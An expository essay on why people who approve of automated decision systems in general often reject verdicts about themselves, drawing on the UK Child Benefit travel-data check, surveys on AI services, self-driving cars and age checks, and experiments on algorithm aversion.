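# Why people who approve of automated decisions in general reject particular decisions about themselves

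## Approving a policy and accepting its verdict

Public bodies, banks and schools use automated systems to make decisions that officials once made by reading a file, such as who keeps a benefit, who gets a loan and what grade a pupil receives. Much of the research on public opinion about these systems measures general attitudes. People who approve of the systems in general often object when one decides against them. They might object because they dislike machines, because they dislike losing or because of how the decision was made, and it is hard for an observer to tell which. It is also not obvious that the approval and the objection conflict.

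A benefit check in the United Kingdom is an ordinary example. Child Benefit goes to around 6.9 million families, and claimants generally have to live in the country to receive it. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, began a large check for claimants who had moved abroad without reporting it. The Home Office, the interior ministry, matched travel data against the list of claimants. If the data suggested a long absence, HMRC opened an enquiry, stopped the payments immediately and sent a letter asking for proof of residence. Some of the people affected had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned through the Republic of Ireland, crossing the land border, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

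One of them might be a mother in Belfast, an invented example based on a real route. Two years earlier a pollster asked her whether government departments should share data about benefit claimants to prevent fraud, and she said yes. Ipsos polled 2,127 UK adults in June 2023 for the Department for Work and Pensions' *Survey of public perceptions of fraud, error and debt* (2023), and 70% found such sharing acceptable. Among people on the department's own benefits, 58% did. Now her money has stopped because of this kind of sharing, and she thinks the decision is unfair.

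Her answer to the pollster is *policy endorsement*, approval of a rule or system in general before a person knows its result for herself. The suspension is a *verdict*, a system's decision about one particular person or request. She is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. *Verdict acceptance* means judging a verdict about oneself to be fair or legitimate, or complying with it. The *endorsement gap* is the difference between policy endorsement and verdict acceptance, in the same people or in comparable groups.

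Researchers measure verdict acceptance through ratings, behaviour or the absence of protest, but the absence of protest is an unreliable measure. HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints and compensation had stayed low. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200. Yet it had also handled more than 22,500 calls about the check, and the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that over 8,000 eligible claimants had lost payments without warning. People who do not complain may have accepted the decision, but they may also have got their money back quickly or given up.

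The Belfast claimant can reject her verdict and still approve of the policy. She might say that it is right to run the checks but that hers reached the wrong result, which may be consistent if she always expected some checks to err. Researchers therefore have to ask about the policy and the verdict separately, since a claimant's low rating of the verdict does not show what she now thinks of the policy.

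### Four comparisons in one case

Between the pollster's question and the stopped payment, several things changed for her at once:

- she went from a general rule to a specific case;
- she went from thinking about other people to thinking about herself;
- she learned the result;
- the result was bad.

Any one of these changes could produce something that looks like an endorsement gap.

People can approve of a rule and reject its application to a particular case even when no machine is involved and they have nothing personally at stake. Applegate, Cullen and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing Public Support for Three-Strikes-and-You're-Out Laws*, surveyed residents of Hamilton County, Ohio, about laws that impose life imprisonment after a third felony conviction. Among the 237 respondents, support was high when the question was broad but fell greatly when it described specific situations that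 the law covered, even though they were judging other people. Similarly, the Belfast claimant may have said yes while picturing a family that had lived in Spain for three years. A description of a parent who came home by road might have changed her answer even if the parent had been a stranger.

Specific cases do not always have this effect. In a survey for the Department for Work and Pensions, Ipsos asked whether banks should flag accounts that look fraudulent, and 64% found this acceptable. It then described a person who had not declared £18,000 in savings, which is above the benefit's £16,000 limit, and 61% found flagging acceptable. Among benefit claimants, acceptance was 53% in this case and 51% for the general question. Another scenario, similar to HMRC's later check, described someone on a pension benefit who goes abroad for three months without telling the department, which airline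 data would reveal. In this case 51% approved, compared with 52% for a general power to collect information on where claimants spend money.

The most likely reason support collapsed in Ohio but held in the British poll is that the British examples stipulated the wrongdoing, so they showed the policy working. If so, a specific case lowers support mainly when it contains something the respondent had not imagined, though two surveys on such different subjects cannot settle this. HMRC's real caseload contained much that respondents might not have imagined. Of the matches it investigated in the 2025 rollout, HMRC confirmed 38% as ineligible. Another 59% either proved eligible or left the exercise after a check for UK employment.

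People can also judge the same case differently when it concerns themselves rather than others. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, showed 200 US adults twelve scenarios, such as a chatbot that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls. Participants rated how far they would seek out each service for themselves and how glad they would be that it existed for others. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings for others were 0.20 higher on average. But as Mathur and colleagues note, a person may not seek a service because she has no use for it. Also, nobody in the study received a decision.

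Another way to study the same contrast is to compare people who have a stake with people who do not. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the United States and Britain whether a public servant or an AI program should handle a hypothetical welfare application, at various combinations of speed and error. On a 100-point scale, welfare claimants were less willing than non-claimants to leave it to the AI, by 5.9 points in the American sample and 5.7 in the British one. This gap is a difference between two groups' support for a policy, and does not measure how much anyone's approval drops after a refusal.

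HMRC's planning illustrates how a burden is easier to approve when it falls on someone else. Its officials foresaw that some eligible claimants would temporarily lose payments. They judged that proving eligibility would be a small administrative burden, and better than making every claimant reconfirm periodically. For people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, proving eligibility meant responding to a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

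Suppose instead that the pollster had asked the Belfast claimant about her own travel records, and she had still said yes. If she objects after the suspension, the person and the rule are the same as before, but she now knows the result. Most people have this before-and-after comparison in mind when they talk about a change of heart. It is easy to get wrong because other things change in the meantime.

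Someone could approve of HMRC's 2024 pilot and object to its 2025 rollout without changing her mind, because the policy changed between the two. In the pilot, HMRC first checked its payroll records for signs of current employment, and it dropped 12% of the matches before contacting anyone. It removed that early check for the rollout, mainly because it had to use temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them. The Home Office also widened its search from the previous twelve months to the previous five years.

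Public opinion also changes over time. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a national survey run with the Alan Turing Institute, found that 59% of people in the UK were concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare, up from 44% two years earlier. The two waves questioned different people, and neither depended on respondents having received a verdict. Researchers who questioned claimants before and after their verdicts could easily mistake a similar shift for an effect of the verdicts, unless they also followed people who had not received one.

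That leaves the contrast between good and bad outcomes. If claimants whose payments continued call the check fair and those whose payments stopped call it unfair, the outcome may well be the reason, but the two groups may also have disagreed from the start. A researcher can rule this out only when chance, or something close to it, assigns the outcomes. The Belfast case is further complicated because the verdict was both unfavourable and wrong. A claimant who really had moved to Spain would also have lost the money, but correctly. If both object, the Belfast claimant may be complaining about the error, while the claimant in Spain can hardly complain of one.

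### The machine, the procedure and the result

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using a machine, because none compares an algorithm's verdict with the same verdict from a human. *Algorithm aversion* is the preference for a human decision maker or adviser over an algorithm that performs as well or better. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) also record looser uses of the term, including a preference for humans in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. The causes they list include a desire for agency and a tendency to forgive human errors more readily than algorithmic ones.

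The answers of British participants in the study by Dong and colleagues give a rough measure of the strict kind. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, the average answer was 45.4 on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), which is a slight preference for humans. The Belfast claimant was angry about the travel data, but we can't tell from that whether she would have minded less if a clerk had misread a passenger list.

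*Procedural justice* is the perceived fairness of how someone reached a decision, rather than of the decision itself. HMRC initially stopped the payments before asking claimants any questions. In the rollout that began in March 2026, it gave them a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension. A claimant might accept a result under the later procedure that she would reject under the earlier one.

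People may be poor at predicting how they will react to procedures. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 65% said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. But Dong and colleagues told some of their British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. The participants believed this, yet their willingness to let the AI decide did not change significantly.

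*Outcome favourability* is whether a verdict is good or bad for the person judging it. Its influence is easy to underrate because people seldom give it as their reason. A claimant who is mainly upset at losing the money may sincerely complain about the computer or the 14-page letter instead.

### Asking the same people twice

Researchers could separate all this by following the same people through a real decision. Before the decision, they would describe the rule as it will operate, including its error rate, and ask whether people approve of it for others and for themselves. After the verdict, they would ask about the rule again and, separately, about the verdict. They would put the same questions to people still waiting. Ideally, they would also randomly assign each file to a person or an algorithm. Following the same people matters because two groups can differ in income, health or past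 dealings with the state, and any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of the verdict.

Few studies do this, partly because it can require a very large sample. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in a population of 6.9 million families, or about one family in 290. A survey of 2,000 claimants before the rollout would have included about seven people who later received a letter. To include 200, researchers would have had to interview about 58,000 claimants. Studying a system that judges a whole cohort at once, such as the one used for English exam grades in 2020, avoids this problem but not the others.

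An agency looking for fraud will not want to warn the people it may suspect. It may not know its error rate in advance, and HMRC could not even tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore payments. Withholding real benefits at random would be unethical. The first interview can also distort the second, since a person who has told a stranger that she approves of a rule may feel pressure to stand by it. The people hit hardest by the decision may also be the least willing to talk again.

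Researchers therefore often settle for studying hypothetical decisions or ones with small stakes. It is unclear which way this biases their results. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research suggesting that people are less averse to algorithms in real decisions than in hypothetical ones. But the people in that research, unlike benefit claimants, were choosing whether to use an algorithm's advice.

### Approval as training material

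Developers of AI models also collect human approval and use it to train or steer a model. This *preference data* consists of people's choices, ratings or endorsed principles. In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers often use many such choices to build a reward model, a program that scores replies so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply people will pick. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so equal scores give 50% and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The developers then train the AI model to produce replies that score highly. Ratings work similarly, except that the person grades one reply at a time. A *constitution* is a written list of principles that guides a model's training or behaviour. In one common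 method, the model itself compares or revises replies using the list, so people approve general principles instead of particular replies. Raters usually judge replies to requests that somebody else might make, and people who endorse a principle do so before they know how it will affect their own requests.

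## Surveys that ask about oneself and about other people

The difference between judging for other people and judging for oneself is the easiest part of the endorsement gap to study, because a researcher can ask about both in one interview. In surveys on AI services, self-driving cars and online age checks, people often support a system more readily than they agree to use it or submit to it. But the difference is usually smaller than the headline figures suggest, and in some surveys it is reversed.

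### Services that people are glad others can use

Mathur and colleagues, who found the average gap of 0.20 between ratings for others and for oneself, made their twelve scenarios by combining four situations with three kinds of agent (a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a remote-controlled robot). They told participants to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human and could store what it recorded. Participants also rated how much they would actively avoid each service. The table gives all three ratings on the 0 to 1 scale, averaged over the three kinds of agent.

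| What the agent does | Would seek it | Would avoid it | Glad it exists for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts you when an elderly parent falls | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Gives directions when you look lost in a hospital | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Monitors your emotions as a patient and alerts staff to distress | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Notices that you are overwhelmed with work and suggests a break | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

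Across the twelve scenarios, the gap between being glad and seeking the service ranged from 0.14, for the chatbot that reports a parent's fall, to 0.23, for the two robots that suggest breaks. The fall alert is the only service that watches somebody other than the respondent, which might be why its chatbot version had the smallest gap. But the situations also differ in setting and stakes, and the study cannot separate these effects.

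The avoidance rating, which Mathur and colleagues regard as the more direct measure of rejection, can be used to check roughly whether the gap only reflects a lack of need. Someone with no use for a hospital robot has no reason to seek or avoid it, so if lack of need explained the gap, both ratings should be low. On average, seeking scored 0.57 and avoidance 0.37. If we count 1 minus avoidance as willingness to put up with a service, this is 0.63, against 0.77 for being glad that others have it. The gap is then about 0.14, compared with 0.20 using the seeking rating. This is only approximate, since a person with no need of a service might instead have answered "neutral" to both questions.

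Participants' reluctance was mild. In all twelve scenarios, the average avoidance rating was below the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants leaned against avoiding the service. They were very glad for others to use it but lukewarm about using it themselves, which falls short of rejecting it.

The wording about others matters too. A service "for others who wanted to use it" imposes nothing on anyone, so a respondent can say they are glad it exists out of respect for other people's choices, even if they think it is a bad idea. The Belfast claimant, in contrast, told the pollster that she approved of a check that people cannot decline.

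The study also did not include a human doing the same job, and people might be just as lukewarm about a nurse who monitors their emotions. Hudecek, Lermer and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Fine for others but not for me*. They gave 266 people a medical diagnosis and treatment recommendation from an online platform. They randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI, a male doctor or a female doctor, and whether participants judged it for themselves or for an average person, which made six groups of about 44 people each. Participants who judged for themselves preferred the human doctors to the AI, while those who judged for an average person showed no preference. The same pattern held for ratings of the diagnosis, the treatment and the risk.

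This is better evidence that the machine itself matters, because the human doctors provide a baseline. If people were just fussier about their own health, they would have rated the human doctors lower too, and the preference for humans would have been the same from both perspectives. People may prefer a human for themselves because they expect a machine to overlook what is particular about their own case, an idea known as uniqueness neglect. Still, the lack of a difference for the average person doesn't show that people regard an AI and a doctor as equally good for others, because a study with groups this small could miss a weaker preference.

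In a third design, researchers ask whether a technology should exist. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, surveyed 197 people about ten uses of AI. They asked 97 participants about five personal health tools, such as a program that plans meals, and the other 100 about AI in five professional roles, such as a lawyer or a teacher. For each use, participants answered yes or no to whether someone should develop the technology, and then whether they would use it if it existed.

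For the health tools, about 84% of answers favoured development and about 76% favoured personal use. (Mun and colleagues scored yes as 1 and no as −1, and reported averages of 0.68 and 0.51, which convert to these percentages.) The gap was no wider for riskier tools. For the meal planner, 93% favoured development and about 85% would use it. For the riskiest of the five, a tool that gives medical assessments before a consultation, 67% favoured development and 62% would use it. Most people who worried about medical advice from an AI seem to have opposed it for everyone, rather than only for themselves.

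### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

The best-known finding of this kind comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. In a typical case, the car can stay on course and kill ten pedestrians, or swerve and kill its own passenger. Participants rated the most moral way to program the cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. They wanted other people to buy cars that minimise deaths, but for themselves they preferred a car that protects its passengers.

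Both answers can come from the same wish to stay alive. Suppose the accident involves one passenger and ten pedestrians. A car that minimises deaths would kill the passenger, while one that protects the passenger would kill all ten pedestrians. Someone who doesn't know which of the eleven she will be has a 1 in 11 chance of dying with the first car and a 10 in 11 chance with the second, so she should favour the first. But a buyer knows she will be the passenger, whom only the second car would save. She does best if everyone else's car minimises deaths while hers protects her. If all buyers reason like this, the roads fill with protective cars and more people die, which is why Bonnefon and colleagues call it a social dilemma.

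A law could resolve the dilemma by requiring every car to minimise deaths, but participants disapproved of such a law and said they would be less willing to buy a self-driving car if it were passed. This makes the study an imperfect example of the endorsement gap. Participants endorsed a moral judgement about how cars should behave and hoped other people would buy cars that behaved that way, but their approval was much weaker for a binding policy that would have covered their own cars. A pollster who asks only which system is most moral may therefore overestimate support for imposing it.

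The preference for protection also partly reflects concern for other passengers. One of the surveys asked people to imagine buying a car in which they would ride alone, with a colleague or with their family. According to the summary in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths, while those who imagined riding with others preferred the protective car. Many parents would presumably accept a risk to themselves that they would refuse for their child. A question about "oneself" can therefore also involve people whom the respondent feels bound to protect.

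Later work supports the first half of the finding more clearly than the second. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a 2023 online study by Joo and Kim, in which participants rated cars that minimise total harm as more ethical and better for society than cars that put their passengers first. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues had people drive a virtual car and choose which of several human-like figures to hit. The drivers generally spared the larger number. This suggests that people who say they favour saving the most lives also act that way under pressure, at least in a simulator, but it doesn't show which cars they would buy.

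Another objection to the finding is that participants knew too little. *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023) suggests that the conflict might disappear if researchers fully explained what a car that minimises deaths does and showed participants the accident from both the passenger's and the pedestrian's position. This is possible, but the paper does not test it with an experiment. The arithmetic above also gives a reason for doubt, because a buyer who fully understands that the car may kill her has, if anything, more reason to choose the other one.

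### Online age checks

Age checks are a more useful case because they are a real policy that many people have experienced. Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that carry pornography, or material on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use effective age checks to keep children away from it. A user might let software estimate her age from a picture of her face, or upload a passport. Either way, the system decides whether to treat her as an adult.

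A week after the rules took effect, the pollster questioned 2,196 British adults for Ipsos' *Britons back Online Safety Act's age checks, but are sceptical of effectiveness* (2025). Support for the checks stood at 69%, but only 48% said that they would be likely to submit proof of age to access a website. For particular services the figure was lower still:

- 38% for messaging apps;
- 37% for social media;
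- 19% for dating apps;
- 14% for pornography sites.

Comparing the 69% with the 14% has the same flaw as the comparison with the hospital robot. People who never visit pornography sites have no reason to prove their age to one, and some who do visit may not want to tell a pollster. It is fairer to compare the 69% with the 48%. The 69% who supported the checks and the 52% who were not likely to go through one add up to 121%, so at least 21% of respondents must be in both groups. That is nearly a third of the supporters. Some of them may have meant only that they would go without the website, which does not obviously conflict with wanting it to have an age check.

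People's willingness to be checked depends heavily on the method. In the same poll, 56% said they were likely to use an email address, 43% a photo or video of their face and 40% photographic ID, while 68% said they were unlikely to use a credit card. People who refuse to give a website their card number may not object to the decision the website makes with it.

This probably explains why support for a policy sometimes falls when a question mentions the burden and sometimes doesn't. Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s, though support softens* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 69% of 1,082 adults supported a law that would use age checks to ban children under 16 from social media. Support fell to 50% if everyone in the country had to upload an ID or credit card. YouGov found no such drop in spring 2026, when it tested two wordings of a question about pornographic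 and other harmful websites. The version that referred to "recent rules requiring age verification" got 75% support. The version that stated that all visitors would have to verify their age got 79%, and strong support rose from 49% to 60%.

The two results are compatible. YouGov told respondents that everyone would be checked but not how, and asked about sites that many of them never visit. Ipsos named two unpopular methods and asked about services that most people use. In the United States, support for requiring people to verify their age before using social media rose from 71% in 2023 to 78% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for a range of social media policies aimed at minors* (2026). Pew didn't name a method either, and respondents might well have answered differently if it had mentioned credit cards.

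YouGov also asked respondents whether they had encountered the new checks, so its poll comes closer than the others to capturing the experience of people subject to automated decisions. About a third had encountered them, and 63% of that group supported the rules. Overall support was 75%, so support among everyone else must have been around 81%. This 18-point gap may overstate how much encountering the checks puts people off, because men were both less supportive than women and more likely to have encountered them. Among men alone, the same calculation gives 57% support for those who had encountered the checks and about 69% for those who had not, a gap of 12 points. Age would probably account for some of the rest, since young men were the least supportive and among the most exposed. Any remaining gap may be an effect of experience, but a clear majority of those who had encountered the checks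 still supported the rules.

People's behaviour after July 2025 was also mixed. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, counted more than 69 million completed checks at 32 services between July and December, 23 times as many as in the previous six months (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). Many people evidently submitted to a check, though one person may account for several. At the same time, estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. Some of the missing visitors will have been children, some were adults who dropped out of the count because they hid their location with a virtual private network (VPN), and others went to different sites. In a poll for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), 45% of the 1,397 pornography users had visited sites without compliant checks. These users may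 still support the policy for the sake of children, but a survey would need to ask the same people about both their views and their behaviour to find out.

### Distrust in general, use in private

People can also be more willing to use AI themselves than to approve of it for society. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) cites a Pew report from September 2025 in which most Americans saw a role for AI in daily life but were more concerned than excited about its spread. In the paper's own survey of 589 Americans, people with more personal experience of AI found its uses more acceptable. Experience may have reassured them, or people who were relaxed about AI may have tried it sooner.

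Something similar happened in Switzerland after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and as many again in the summer of 2023. They asked how acceptable it was for an AI system to make seven decisions, including who gets a loan, a job interview or release from prison. Between the two surveys, the share of answers that called this "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share that wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Yet by the second survey, about 45% of respondents had at least tried ChatGPT.

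Private use of ChatGPT spread while approval of automated decisions fell. This is weak evidence of a reverse gap, because using a chatbot is different from approving of automated decisions. A person can consistently let a chatbot draft a letter and want a human to decide on parole. The respondents who started using ChatGPT also may not have been the ones who became more sceptical.

The professional roles in the survey by Mun and colleagues are a cleaner test, because the same people were asked whether each AI should be developed and whether they would use it. For four of the five roles, more people would use the AI than thought it should be developed. Only 38% thought an AI elementary school teacher should be developed, but 43% would use one. For IT support, the figures were 83% and 89%. The exception was the AI telemarketer, which 63% thought should be developed and 46% would use, perhaps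 because few people want sales calls from anyone.

These differences are small, but they have a sensible explanation. Mun and colleagues asked participants what would change their minds. For the professional roles, about half of the answers mentioned effects on society, for example that an AI lawyer might put too many human lawyers out of work. Someone who worries about this has a reason to oppose developing the system. If it already exists, though, her refusal to use it will save hardly any jobs, and she might as well have the cheap legal advice. The car buyer faces the reverse of this problem, but in both cases what is best for one person to do differs from what that person would like everybody to do. On this account, whether people seem keener on a system for others or for themselves depends partly on who is harmed, which is the passengers for a car that minimises deaths and human lawyers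 for an AI that gives legal advice.

### Using a service and accepting its decision

One of the professional roles was an interviewer who decides whether people qualify for government support, which is close to the Belfast claimant's situation. Here too, participants were more willing to use the AI than to have someone develop it, although they were less confident in this answer than in their answers about using any of the other professional systems. But it is unclear what "using" such an interviewer means. An applicant might be happy to answer its questions at midnight instead of queuing at an office, but still be angry if it rejected her claim.

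Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys. They define acceptance as willingness to use AI. Accepting a particular decision is different, because it comes after the decision and often concerns a system the person never chose. People can be willing to use a system and reject its decision, or accept a decision from a system they would rather not have used. A borrower who picks a bank for its instant automated decisions may call it unfair when the bank refuses her a loan. Another borrower, who would have preferred to see a manager, may read the reasons for the refusal and agree with them.

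Hypothetical questions also add some uncertainty. Almost three quarters of the participants in the study by Mathur and colleagues had never used a robot, yet each rated eight robot scenarios, and some may have formed an opinion only because someone asked for one. Hudecek and colleagues gave their participants something more definite to judge, a diagnosis with a recommended treatment, but no participant was waiting for a real test result.

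Among YouGov's respondents who had encountered a real age check, 63% still supported the rules. They could include people who had passed in seconds, people who had left the site when it asked for a photo and people whom the software had wrongly taken for children. Only the last group had received an unfavourable decision. The poll asked respondents about the rules but not whether the decision in their own case had been fair.

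## Experiments on whether people want an algorithm to decide

When an age check mistakes an adult for a child, that adult sees the software make an error. Psychologists have studied how such errors change people's opinion of an algorithm, mostly by having them choose between a statistical model and a human judge. The results suggest some reasons why approval might drop once a system is in use. But the participants were usually choosing a tool rather than waiting for a decision about themselves, so the experiments are limited evidence for why people who approve of automated decisions in general reject particular ones.

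### Watching a model make mistakes

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with human judges at tasks such as predicting academic performance, and found that the formulas did better. The experts were sceptical. For decades, anecdotes about such scepticism were the main evidence that people distrust algorithms.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested when the distrust appears. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They had to predict how well real past students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups:

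- one made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers;
- one saw 15 of the model's predictions and the right answers;
- one did both;
- one saw nothing.

Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten predictions that came within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. This cost them money, since the model's predictions earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own earned $1.38. Even those who had watched the model beat them were less likely to choose it. The pattern was similar when the alternative was a stranger's predictions. It also held when people ranked US states by number of departing air passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

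Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get about 17 right themselves. The actual figures were 6 and 2. Seeing results roughly halved both expectations, to 15 for the model and 8 for themselves, so people did notice their own errors. Yet average confidence in the model fell from 3.75 to 3.34 on a five-point scale, while confidence in their own predictions hardly changed (2.92 and 2.78).

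Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare the model with a human on specific skills. They thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes. This might explain the different treatment, because a clerk who can learn may not repeat her mistake, whereas a fixed formula will treat the next identical file the same way.

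The participants saw 10 or 15 results. A benefit claimant usually sees only one, but a single mistake can still reasonably change her opinion a great deal. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that a new system wrongly stops 1 payment in 100, and a 10% chance that it wrongly stops 1 in 5. The error rate she expects is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. If the system then wrongly stops her own payment, by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) the chance that it has the higher error rate rises from 10% to 69%, and the error rate she expects rises to about 14%. Someone who already knew from long experience that clerks wrongly stop 2.9% of payments would have no reason to revise that figure after one more mistake. So it can be rational to lose confidence faster in an unfamiliar machine than in a familiar kind of official. This reasoning does not justify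 the choice of participants who had seen both records and still bet on the worse one.

Her neighbours, whose payments continued, have seen no mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they cannot see the errors. General approval of a system could therefore persist despite thousands of errors if only the person affected sees each one, at least until a newspaper reports them.

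However, seeing an algorithm make errors changes people's minds about the policy itself. A claimant who now expects an error rate of 14% has a reason to stop supporting the policy as well as to reject the decision about her. Seeing errors can explain why support for a system falls among the people it has dealt with, but not why someone would still support the system while rejecting its decision about her.

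### When people prefer the algorithm

In the 2015 paper, participants who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human, as Logg, Minson and Moore pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). But other researchers often cited the paper as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general.

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The researchers measured the *weight on advice*, which is the change in the estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, hears 163 and changes her answer to 152, she has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, so her weight on advice is 45%. All 202 participants in the photograph experiment received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.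 The average weight on advice was 45% in the algorithm group and 30% in the other group.

The result was similar for predictions of song rankings (37% against 21%) and of whether a stranger would find somebody attractive (38% against 26%). When participants could choose whose advice to see, 39 of 52 picked the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

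This preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Professional forecasters gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The two papers are compatible, because the participants who favoured the algorithm had not seen it make mistakes. Similarly, people polled about a proposed system have no record to look at, and they may imagine that it will nearly always be right. Support measured before a system starts may therefore be about as high as it will ever be. This might partly explain why people appear to have changed their minds when they are asked again later and know more about the system.

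### What the pooled experiments show

By 2025, two large meta-analyses had combined the results of many experiments. Both use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). In the photograph experiment, the averages differed by 15 percentage points and the standard deviation was about 36, so d was 0.42. In the meta-analyses, d is positive when people responded better to AI and negative when they responded better to humans.

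*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants in two decades of research on consumers. The average d was −0.21, or about 5 points lower for AI on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who judged an AI will have a more favourable opinion than a randomly chosen person who judged a human about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion.

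Aversion was stronger in areas such as transport and public safety than in business and management. It was weaker in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. This seems to conflict with surveys such as the Swiss one, in which acceptance of automated decisions fell after the release of ChatGPT. But those respondents were judging whether AI should make decisions about things like loans and parole, and a person can consider an AI as competent as a human and still not want it to make such decisions.

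Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, and tried to explain why some studies find that people prefer AI and others find that they prefer humans. They argue that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual, and that they otherwise prefer a human. On average, people preferred AI when both conditions were met (d = 0.27) and a human when they were not (d = −0.50).

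The table breaks this down further, using figures from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* that exclude eight outliers. The last column gives the range that should contain a new study's result four times out of five.

| How people see the task | Average d | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personalisation unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personalisation necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
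| AI less capable, personalisation necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, personalisation unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Three of the four ranges include zero, so the framework predicts average results much better than the result of any single study. Aversion is consistent only in the second row, where people think the AI is more capable but want individual attention, though this row has the fewest studies. Qin and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much they involve logic or emotion, but this did not predict when people prefer AI.

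The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, while Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to robots than to algorithms without a body. This may be because they pooled different sets of studies, but the conflict is a reason not to rely too much on the finer comparisons in either.

### Thinking of oneself as an exception

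People may feel a stronger need for personalisation when a decision is about themselves, which could help explain the endorsement gap. In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed that patients prefer human doctors to equally accurate machines mainly because of uniqueness neglect, the fear of being treated as a standard case. Dietvorst and colleagues had already found a hint of this concern. Their participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but saw no such advantage when the task was to rank states.

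Longoni and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

The most relevant study varied who the patient was. Participants resisted the AI when the patient was themselves or another person with unique characteristics, but not when the patient was an average person, who has, almost by definition, nothing unusual for a machine to miss. The study therefore doesn't show that people accept AI for others in general, because participants also wanted a human for another person whom they saw as distinctive.

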